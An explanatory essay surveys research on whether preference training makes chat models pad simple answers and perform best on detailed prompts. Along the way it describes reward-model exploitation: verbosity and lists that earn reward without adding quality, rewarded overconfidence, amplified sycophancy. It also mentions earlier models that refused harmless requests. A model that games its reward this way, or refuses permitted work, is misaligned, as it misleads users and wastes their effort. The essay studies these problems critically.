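# Does preference training make chat models overdo simple requests and do their best only on complex ones?

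## The claim, its four parts, and how preference training works

Developers first train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to predict text, then train them further to act as assistants. One part of this further training, preference training, moves a model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. Some users and researchers suspect that it makes models overdo simple requests and use their full ability only on complex ones. For example, a user who asks for the capital of Australia may get Canberra, followed by a heading, some background on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, and an offer to go on. A user who sends the same model a page of specification for merging two customer databases, with the file formats, the rule for duplicates and a few expected outputs, may get a program that does what the page asked and little more.

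The hypothesis combines four claims:

1. Chat models over-elaborate on simple prompts. They produce text, formatting, reasoning, code or files beyond what the request needs.
2. The extra output makes the answers worse.
3. Complex prompts bring out more of a model's ability than simple prompts do.
4. Preference training causes both patterns.

Evidence for one part of the claim is often weak evidence for the others, or none. Over-elaboration can be harmless. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the reply begins with "Canberra", they can stop reading there. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) lists reading effort, energy use and per-token fees among the drawbacks of surplus text. These are real, but they are a different kind of harm from a wrong answer. Surplus text might also do damage whenever it appears, but appear rarely.

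The claim about complex prompts would probably hold for a human contractor too, because a page of specification contains information that a one-line request leaves out, and most people work better with it. The opening contrast is also misleading, because a question about a capital city gives a model no chance to show skill, so a good program will always look like more ability than a good one-word answer. A fair test keeps the task fixed and varies the prompt. It measures the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the best score a model reaches on a task under any tested prompt and its score under the prompt in question.

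Preference training could be responsible for one pattern and not the other. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model (the model before anyone makes it into an assistant) and the preference-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the report attributes the exam ability mainly to the initial training on text. If that holds more widely, preference training might lengthen answers without changing ability much. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test of this, though, since they leave no room for elaboration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, describes a contrary case in which the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by revising only the training that follows the base model. That revision covered every later stage, so preference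 data cannot explain the whole gain. Lambert thinks such training mostly draws out potential the base model already has, though he expects this to fit light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used for frontier models.

### What "simple" and "complex" can mean

A simple prompt is a request that a short answer satisfies. People also call prompts simple when they are short, easy or underspecified, but a prompt can have one of these properties without the others.

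A short prompt can pose a very hard problem that needs more than a one-line reply. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes it as simple to explain and mathematically deep, and Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about it stood until an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Liam Price, an amateur, solved another open Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, according to heise online's *Creative solution*.

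An easy prompt asks for something the model can get right with little work, however long the prompt is. A one-line question about the capital of Australia is easy, and so is a two-thousand-word email thread followed by a question about which day the meeting falls on.

An underspecified prompt leaves out information the model needs to tell which answer the user wants. For example, the best reply to "Fix this", with nothing attached, is a brief question. Such prompts are common. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) classified a random sample of queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found more than 23% of them severely underspecified. Underspecified prompts also make it hard to judge whether an answer is too elaborate. Lambert compares two answers to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The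 other has a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, daily habits and a closing rule. Whether the longer answer is excessive depends on who is asking, which the prompt doesn't specify.

The distinction matters for reading test results. YapBench, Borisov and colleagues' benchmark for surplus text, contains 304 prompts for which a brief reply is right: 126 one-fact questions, 118 requests for a single line of code or a single command, and 60 inputs too vague or empty to act on. For each prompt, the team wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, and they count the characters a model produces beyond that length. When the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the excess is padding around a fact. When the prompt is "fix this", the minimal answer is a request for clarification, so a long reply usually means that the model guessed at a task, which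 is a different fault and may have a different cause.

"Complex" can also mean several things, since a complex prompt may have a hard task, many requirements or a lot of context. For example, the unit distance problem is much harder than a wedding seating plan with thirty stated constraints, but it has almost no requirements. Useful additions to a prompt also don't always add detail. According to Scientific American, OpenAI only had to tell GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up for it to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem more than half a century old. Such encouragement contains no information about the task, so if it raises a model's score, it adds to the elicitation gap without supporting the idea that detailed requests bring out ability.

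### From base model to chat model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem an objective mismatch, because the training aims to capture the statistics of language while a user wants help with a particular goal. Lambert illustrates this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model that has gone through the later stages of training, replies with one sentence naming Bush and another giving the dates of his two terms.

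So on this one-fact prompt, assistant training as a whole made the output much shorter, and the remaining excess is a sentence about dates. The claim that preference training lengthens answers must therefore be a comparison with the model just before that stage, not with the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes between pretraining and preference training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the next-token training on those. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples. Because SFT works by imitation, it can pass on the length and layout of the examples as readily as their content. SFT could therefore be an alternative explanation for any tendency to overdo simple requests.

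The next step is to collect preference judgments, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The mark usually applies to the whole answer. If a correct fact with three paragraphs of background beats a muddled reply, the data does not show how much of the preference was due to the fact and how much to the background.

Developers then fit a reward model to these judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, meant to predict how much people would like the answer. The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley-Terry formula:

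P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring answer about 62%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judgments people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer). The formula has no separate terms for correctness, tone or layout, so anything that tends to accompany winning answers can raise the score. Length bias, a preference for longer answers that their quality does not explain, could enter this way.

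The last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the reinforcement learning itself. The chat model writes answers to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drag the model towards anything the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

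maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_SFT the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

Lambert derives the solution by dividing the objective by −β, which turns it into a KL divergence between π and another distribution, plus a term that π does not affect. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same. The ideal trained model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), the SFT model's own probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

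As an invented example, suppose the SFT model is four times as likely to answer "Canberra" as to answer with three paragraphs, and judges favour the paragraphs by 62% to 38%, a score gap of 0.5. With β at 1, the odds of the paragraphs against the short answer rise from 1:4 to about 1:2.4, so the short answer is still more likely. With β at 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by exp(5), about 148, which makes the paragraphs some 37 times as likely as the short answer. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a weak preference among judges can still turn into something the model does nearly every time.

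Preference training need not produce over-elaboration, because the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt as well as the answer. If judges wanted one word when the prompt asked for a capital city and a full treatment when it asked for a specification, and the reward model captured this, the same objective would push the chat model to answer each prompt that way. For the hypothesis to be right, either judges must favour elaboration even on simple questions, or the reward model must give elaborate answers to simple questions the kind of scores that such answers earned on complex ones. The first cause would lie in the judges' preferences and the second in the reward model's failure to generalise, so they call for different remedies.

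Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the SFT model as the reference.

Lambert prints two explanations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, one from a version of Tülu 3 70B after SFT only and one from a version after DPO. The SFT version gives four paragraphs of continuous prose. The DPO version covers similar ground at greater length, with five numbered points under bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, even though the developers used a form of DPO that controls for length. A single open-ended prompt does not establish over-elaboration on simple requests, but the comparison is suited to testing the causal claim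 because the two versions had the same training up to the preference stage. Such comparisons are seldom possible with commercial chat models, because their developers now run many rounds of training and mix in other kinds, including reasoning training on problems with checkable answers, which may also add text.

### "Over-calibration" and calibration

The hypothesis is sometimes called "over-calibration", meaning preference training pushed so far that its habits appear where they do not fit. The established term is over-optimization, which Lambert explains as training that keeps improving a stand-in for the goal, here the reward model's score, after the goal itself has stopped improving and started to suffer. His examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. In 2023, people began applying a looser label, "too much RLHF", to models that refused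 harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method for those refusals, since the developers' choice of data and the instructions they gave the deployed model also contributed. It may be inaccurate to blame the method for surplus text for the same reason.

The closest published idea to this hypothesis is perhaps in *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of twenty case reports on faulty model behaviour. It classifies seven of them as "RLHF performance artifacts", which it attributes to optimization that goes too far or in the wrong direction. One case is a model that does not stop, supposedly because RLHF rewards looking thorough, and another is a model that does not ask for clarification. Case reports can suggest such a mechanism, but they are weak evidence for it without a comparison between models that differ only in their preference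 training.

Calibration normally means a match between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong in three cases out of ten.

Preference training seems to damage calibration in this sense. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that the base model was well calibrated and became clearly less so after the later training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and assistant versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. Assistant training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and widened the typical gap between confidence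 and accuracy by 13.1 points. These figures measure the combined effect of all the later training stages.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating preference training by comparing preference-trained models with their own SFT versions. The preference-trained models stated higher confidence. The researchers also gave reward models identical answers with either a high or a low confidence score appended. The reward models clearly favoured the high score, even on answers that human judges had rejected. This is a useful precedent for the hypothesis because it shows that a surface feature can earn reward whatever the quality of the answer. But stated confidence can vary independently of length. A model can answer "Canberra" in one word with far too much certainty, or spread the same answer over ten paragraphs and report a confidence that matches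 how often it is right.

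## The view that preference training rewards elaboration

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it listed among the model's limitations that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model. OpenAI blamed over-optimization and a bias in the training data toward "longer answers that look more comprehensive", which the people comparing answers preferred. It gave no measurements and did not say whether the problem was worst on simple questions. It listed ChatGPT's habit of guessing what an ambiguous request meant, instead of asking, as a separate limitation and did not attribute it to these causes.

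Later research develops this into a three-step argument. People comparing answers somewhat prefer longer ones, the reward model learns to use length as a proxy for quality, and reinforcement learning then turns the slight preference into a strong tendency to write long answers. This can happen even if nobody involved wants a long answer to a simple question.

### A slight lean among judges

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer of two answers was the preferred one, where chance would be 50%. The longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open questions, and 59.6% on Stack, a set of technical questions where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. The figure was 63.1% on RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt designed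 to make it worse. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the length bias in human preference data as consistent but modest.

Of twelve text features compared in one study, length had the strongest link with people's ratings of chat model answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in late 2023. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt and scored them from 1 to 100. Answers one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with another 1.9 points. Of the participants, 24% asked for more length or detail at least once and only 7% asked for less, though this count misses many indirect requests.

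Longer answers may be better, so these figures do not establish a bias toward length itself. Chen's participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, but the researchers had no independent check on those ratings. Length and quality are hard to separate even deliberately. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated answers at several levels of quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. They then asked 12 of their annotators to compare the best answers with new, longer versions of weaker ones. They warn that this still does not isolate length, since a longer version may contain more useful analysis.

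The data also provide little evidence about the simplest prompts. Chen and colleagues left out answers of fewer than three words, so their analysis could not include a bare "Canberra". The median answer had only 57 words, and someone could prefer 80 words to 40 on an open question and still prefer one word when asking for a capital city.

Developers often use models instead of people as judges, which may strengthen the preference for longer replies. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a collection of conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. People tended to favour the longer reply. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them when they chose the longer reply, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. Saito and colleagues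 warn that a chat model trained on such judgments may give verbose replies to simple questions.

### From a lean to a shortcut

The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained exaggerated the 56% lean toward longer answers, though a reward model could in principle reproduce it exactly. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers and correlated their lengths with their scores. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The correlation was strongest on WebGPT even though its labels had the weakest lean.

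The likely reason is that the WebGPT judgments are hard to predict from anything but length. A judge's real reasons may be subtle and inconsistent, while length is easy for any model to learn. The WebGPT reward model matched only 61.5% of held-out preferences, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also tracked each reward model's confidence in its training pairs over several passes through the data. On most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. On the pairs where it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

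The researchers then balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation fell to about zero and the reward model still matched 62% of preferences. On WebGPT, the correlation also vanished, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, so the model learned almost nothing from the balanced data. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing.

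Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in reward models for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Length and score had correlations of 0.18 to 0.39 in three models, but these figures are not directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues, who compared answers to the same prompt. To remove the bias, Shen and colleagues trained a large reward model and a small one jointly. They gave the small model noisy input so that it could learn little beyond crude features such as length, which left the large model to learn the rest. They then used only the large model for reinforcement learning.

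Debiasing the reward model helped most with a chat model based on Alpaca, a version of Llama that had been through SFT. Its answers grew by 34% under the ordinary reward model and by 14% under the debiased one. The debiased version scored 57% with human judges, counting a tie as half a win. The other two chat models' answers grew by less than 8% even under the ordinary reward. Although the Alpaca model's answers grew most, its correlation between length and reward was the weakest of the three. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a reward model's correlation with length may be a poor predictor of how much the chat model's answers will grow.

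The shortcut also appears in a newer reward model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, report a correlation of 0.53 for that model, even though the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average.

### How reinforcement learning amplifies it

Singhal and colleagues also ran the fullest early test of the last step. After SFT, they trained Llama-7B models further with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time, separately on each of the three datasets. They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on length.

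| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

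To estimate the share of the reward gain that was not due to length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any improvement within a band could not have come from a large change in length. On WebGPT there was almost none. That estimate is shaky because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, but a second run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model still put the share at only 15%. The 53% on Stack may be too high, since answers there started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

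The length-only reward, 1 − |length/target − 1|, is highest when an answer hits a target length (156 tokens on WebGPT). It doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, relevant or readable, yet models trained on it did about as well against the SFT model as those trained on human or synthetic preferences. However, the judges were OpenAI models simulating human annotators, and they may have a length bias of their own.

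That bias cannot be the full explanation, though. The researchers also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained model, but won only 48% of the time. So training for length seems to have changed the content of the answers as well as their length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty caused this, because repetitive filler would take a model further from its starting point than fuller description would. If they are right, rewarding length can add some content as well as padding.

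One of their printed examples is a simple multiple-choice question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before preference training, the model answered in a few words that a magnet would separate paper cups from plastic cups, which is wrong. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went on for about 150 words, ruling out the other options and misdescribing how the magnet works. The second answer over-elaborates, since a letter would have been enough, but it is better than the first.

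In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) found still larger gaps between the preference data and the trained model's behaviour. In their summarization data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training roughly doubled the length of the model's summaries. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training about 50% of the model's answers did. Judges' preferences therefore cannot directly explain the increase, and the reward models must have generalised badly from something else in the data. Averaging the scores of five separately pretrained reward models did not eliminate the problem, because all five made the same error.

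Whether training lengthens or shortens answers depends on the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer for factual consistency with its source, its summaries became shorter and left out more numbers, presumably because a short summary has fewer chances to be wrong. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness whose scores fell slightly with length, and reinforcement learning on those scores did not lengthen answers. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning lengthens text by itself. Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues formally that optimization can amplify a model's tendency to agree with its user but does not create it, so the tendency must come from the learned reward.

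Fixing the reward should therefore fix the problem, and sometimes it does. On Stack, the length-balanced data led to answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with the SFT model's 203, and the simulated judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. Attempts to limit length during the reinforcement learning itself worked less well. Answers were usually shorter than under standard training but longer than the SFT model's, and several runs failed to raise the reward.

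Penalizing length can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on every token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither side effect occurred when they ran the same training without the penalty. They conclude that penalizing one feature leads training to favor the next feature that earns a high score from the reward model. So a developer who corrects for length may still get a model that overdoes something else.

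### Why simple prompts would show it most

Even a bias that is the same for every prompt could produce the pattern that users complain about. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a prompt needs an answer of n words and the reward for an answer of L words is:

reward = bL − (c/2)(L − n)²

The first term is the length bias, which adds b for every word regardless of the prompt. The second is a penalty that reflects the judges' reasonable preference for an answer of the right length. The penalty is small when L is near n and grows as the gap widens, at a rate set by c. The reward is highest when one more word would add as much through the bias as it would subtract through the penalty, that is, when b = c(L − n). The length that maximizes the reward is therefore n + b/c.

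If b/c is 100 words, a question that needs 5 words gets 105, and a specification that needs 1,000 words gets 1,100. Both answers have the same surplus, but the first is 21 times as long as it should be and the second is 10% too long, which few readers would notice. A uniform bias therefore looks extreme on simple prompts and slight on complex ones. The formula leaves out the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which would reduce the surplus in both cases.

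Chen and colleagues' ratings suggest that the bias is not quite uniform. The link between length and score averaged 5.6 points, and it was stronger for longer prompts, by about 1.4 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. That makes it roughly 4.2 points for fairly short prompts and 6.9 for fairly long ones. If b/c varied in the same proportion, with, say, 75 words for the simple question and 125 for the specification, the answers would have 80 and 1,125 words, and the simple one would still be far more out of proportion.

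The illustration depends more on another assumption, that judges measure surplus in words. They might respond to proportions instead, so that going from 5 words to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Replacing L and n in the formula with their logarithms gives a best length of n × exp(b/c), which makes every answer too long by the same factor. If that factor were 2, nobody would complain about the ten-word answer, and the surplus on the complex prompt would be more annoying. The view depends on judges, or the reward models that imitate them, responding more to the number of extra words than to the proportion.

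The experiments above don't settle this, because none of them sorted prompts by how long an answer they needed. Singhal and colleagues report average increases of 130, 54 and 35 tokens with three different reward models, on mostly open-ended questions.

### What the view needs for complex prompts

This mechanism predicts claim 1, that chat models over-elaborate on simple prompts, but it does not explain why they would do better work on complex ones. In the formula, a complex prompt differs from a simple one only in having a larger n. Its answer has the same surplus, and nothing makes it more correct. The mechanism could still make models seem more capable on complex prompts, because the surplus that spoils a short answer is less noticeable in a long one.

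The habits preference training instils, such as covering side cases and laying out the parts of an answer, plausibly help on complex tasks. But they should help with a hard task whether the user describes it in one line or in a page. Claim 3 therefore follows from preference training only if the training widens the elicitation gap, so that the chat model loses more from a terse description of a task than the SFT model did.

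Preference training could have this effect if it taught a model two ways of answering. Judges have little to check an answer against when the prompt is short, so they may prefer answers that look thorough, and the model learns to write them. A detailed prompt lets judges check each requirement, so the model learns to meet the requirements. A page of specification would then make the model work more carefully, even on a task it could have done just as well from one line.

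If rewarding elaboration explains both why chat models overdo simple requests and why they do their best only on complex ones, length should matter less to judges as prompts become more detailed. Chen and colleagues found that it matters more as prompts become longer. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because longer prompts often need longer answers and a long prompt does not always state many requirements.

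## The view that short prompts leave too much unsaid

A simpler explanation for better work on complex prompts is that a detailed prompt gives the model information it would otherwise lack. On this view, a longer prompt does not release any hidden ability. Long answers to short prompts can also be reasonable, because a short prompt often fits several intentions. When the model cannot determine which one the user has in mind, covering several may be the best response.

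### A login page with four unstated requirements

Suppose a user asks a model to "write a login page" without mentioning several things they want. People should sign in with an email address instead of a username, accounts should lock after five wrong passwords, and the page should have a link for resetting a forgotten password and work without any outside code library.

As an invented example, suppose that half of the people who send this request want each of these four things and half want the opposite, independently of the other three. Suppose also that the model correctly builds whatever it chooses 95% of the time. On the bare request, it meets each requirement with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and all four with probability 0.475⁴, or about 5%. If the user states the requirements, the model doesn't have to guess, and the probability of meeting all four rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

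The model is equally skilled and careful with both prompts. The score rises by 76 points because the grader checks four things that only one prompt mentions. The elicitation gap would include all 76 points, even though they come from added information. Someone looking for hidden ability therefore has to keep both the task and the information fixed.

The same uncertainty can justify a long answer. Suppose a user loses b minutes asking again for a missing feature and c minutes reading past or deleting an unwanted one. If a fraction p of users want the feature, including it saves time on average when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or when p is greater than c/(b + c). If b is 10 and c is 1, the model should include any feature that more than one user in eleven would want. A user who wanted two boxes and a button may find the result overdone, even though it was the best guess. The model could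 also ask, which would often take less time than either mistake.

### Experiments that add or remove information

A prompt can fail because it leaves out one fact. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied prompts by 80 students who had taken only one programming course. The students saw a few test cases for a function and described what it should do. An older OpenAI model then wrote the code from the description, without seeing the tests. One student correctly explained how to total a grocery bill with tax, but the code failed until the student added that the result should have two decimal places.

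The researchers listed the facts each task required, usually three to six. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every fact and 40% when they lacked at least one. Students who supplied every fact may have written better prompts in other ways too. But wording seems to have mattered little, since replacing the students' loose vocabulary with standard technical terms produced no reliable improvement.

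In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) varied the amount of detail in the prompt. They had GPT-4.1 write a full description of each of 284 programming problems, then had another model condense each one into summaries of 10 to 200 words. The least detailed prompt gave only the function's name and inputs, with any code it depended on. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It solved 80% with a 50-word summary and 86% with a 100-word summary. The full description did no better than the 100-word summary or HumanEval's original prompts.

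On a harder set of parallel-computing problems, the same model scored 48% with no description, 67% with the original prompts and 97% with the full descriptions. GPT-4.1 wrote the full descriptions step by step from the reference solutions, and the researchers revised any that this same model failed with too often. Much of the gain from 67% to 97% therefore probably came from telling the model how to solve the problem. Those steps are also information missing from the original prompts, but a user who could supply them would already have done much of the work.

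The effect of removing information from a prompt depends on what remains. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) deleted one constraint from each prompt and tested ten models. The average pass rate fell by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, from about 73%, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, from about 24%. The models had fewer correct answers to lose on LiveCodeBench, but Akli and colleagues attribute the smaller drop mainly to redundancy. LiveCodeBench problems come with worked examples, limits and format rules, which often imply the missing constraint. If information is what matters, deleting words that the rest of the prompt implies should have little effect.

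Deleting a constraint sometimes helped. On LiveCodeBench, it broke an average of 39 correct solutions per model and fixed 29 incorrect ones. In a problem about visiting cities by road, a model used a wrong shortcut until the researchers removed the upper limit on road lengths. The limit may have led it to recall a memorised solution. Some of these changes are probably chance, because the researchers took only one answer per prompt and any small edit can change the result on a borderline problem. But on 14 problems, at least two models improved and none got worse.

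*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers three tasks other than code generation: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The researchers collected twenty requirements that people might have for each task. Each prompt stated ten of them, and the researchers checked the answers against all twenty. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out.

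But the models often guessed unstated requirements correctly, meeting them at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues think models learn the common format requirements in post-training. If so, an unrequested summary may come more from a guess about users in general, formed during training, than from a reading of the particular prompt.

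However, the models met stated requirements less reliably when a prompt listed many of them. They met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

The experiment most like the login page is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It gave 48 computer tasks to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. It tested five models, each with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Some instructions were complete and others left out the goal, the context or the constraints, but all the work was graded against the complete version.

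| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished within the constraints | Mean tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0% | 138,000 |

When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished run broke at least one of the missing rules. The success rate fell to zero partly because the researchers had supplied tools that break those rules. Even so, a success rate can fall sharply while the ability to do the work stays the same.

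The token counts are also some evidence against the suggestion that preference training teaches models to work more carefully when a prompt is detailed. Agents used the most tokens when the context was missing, perhaps because they had to search for the right data. Token counts are only a crude measure of care, though.

### What a chatbot does with a vague request

In a 2024 study, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland examined how GPT-4 handles missing information. A language model sorted 600 English OpenAssistant queries and classed 142 of them, more than 23%, as severely underspecified, meaning that they lacked something important and would be difficult to answer well without it. One was a request for places to park near 72nd Street.

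The researchers sorted GPT-4's replies mainly into five types:

- a refusal
- a direct answer
- a hedge, which gives several answers for different circumstances
- a clarifying reply, with up to three questions
- an interrogation, with more than three

GPT-4 mostly answered directly, even when the query was severely underspecified. It hedged and asked questions more often as queries left out more information.

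This fits poorly with the idea that long answers are an attempt to cover several intentions, since hedges are the replies that openly cover several. The researchers also wrote requests for films, gifts and plants in which they controlled how many of the user's preferences they showed GPT-4. When they showed it at most one, its direct answers were longer than its hedges because it added explanations and extended its lists of recommendations. Of these additions, only the longer lists could suit more tastes.

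Herlihy and colleagues then simulated users who wanted films and would answer questions about their preferences. They scored each conversation by the average share of those preferences that each recommended film met. Asking first scored zero in the opening turn but led to better recommendations in the next, especially when the request had revealed little. Hedging scored below answering directly. This scoring is somewhat unfair to hedges, because a list with one perfect film and nine poor ones gets a low average even if the user only wants one film.

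The researchers tried two ways of getting GPT-4 to ask more questions. The first was a standing instruction to ask about important missing facts and otherwise answer directly. With this instruction, GPT-4 asked questions when a request was vague and answered directly when it was complete, and its recommendations improved most on the vaguest requests. A milder instruction, to consider whether it had enough information, barely changed its behaviour. The second method used records of past conversations. For each new request, it found the five most similar earlier ones, identified which type of reply had led to the best result, and instructed GPT-4 to reply that way. This did slightly better than the standing instruction.

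The standing instruction contained no information about anyone's taste in films. Users supplied that information, but GPT-4 seldom asked for it until the researchers told it to. Knowing when to ask is also an ability, and GPT-4 used it only partly under the default prompt. However, the simulated users answered every question they could, and real users may lose patience.

### Questions that leave nothing open

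The view is weakest on simple requests that are fully specified. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia has left nothing important unsaid, so adding a paragraph about Sydney and Melbourne does not clear up any doubt about what they want.

A defender could reply that a few users would enjoy the paragraph and that the others can skip it with little effort. In the formula above, a small enough c justifies almost any addition. But the same reasoning would justify an answer of any length to any question. The view is testable only if it predicts that surplus text shrinks as requests become more specific. One way to test this is to compare answers to the vague inputs in YapBench with answers to its one-fact questions. If models pad the one-fact answers as well, something other than missing information must be responsible, such as the length bias in reward models.

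### Whether preference training discourages questions

The two explanations can also work together. Users leave things out, and preference training may discourage models from asking about them, which would be the easiest remedy. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that training has this effect because the people who compare answers usually judge one reply at a time. A judge comparing a finished login page with a question about passwords will probably prefer the page, because the benefit of the question would come one turn later, which the judge never sees.

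If that is the cause, developers could change what the judges see. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a scheme in which annotators judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. If the question and a direct answer do equally well, the scheme favors the direct answer, so the model does not learn to ask needlessly. Preference training under this scheme could encourage useful questions.

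The main evidence that ordinary preference training discourages clarifying questions comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took conversations in which one person gave another emotional support and had models write the supporter's next message. They then checked whether the models asked follow-up questions, asked for clarification or acknowledged what the other person had said at the same points as the human supporters did.

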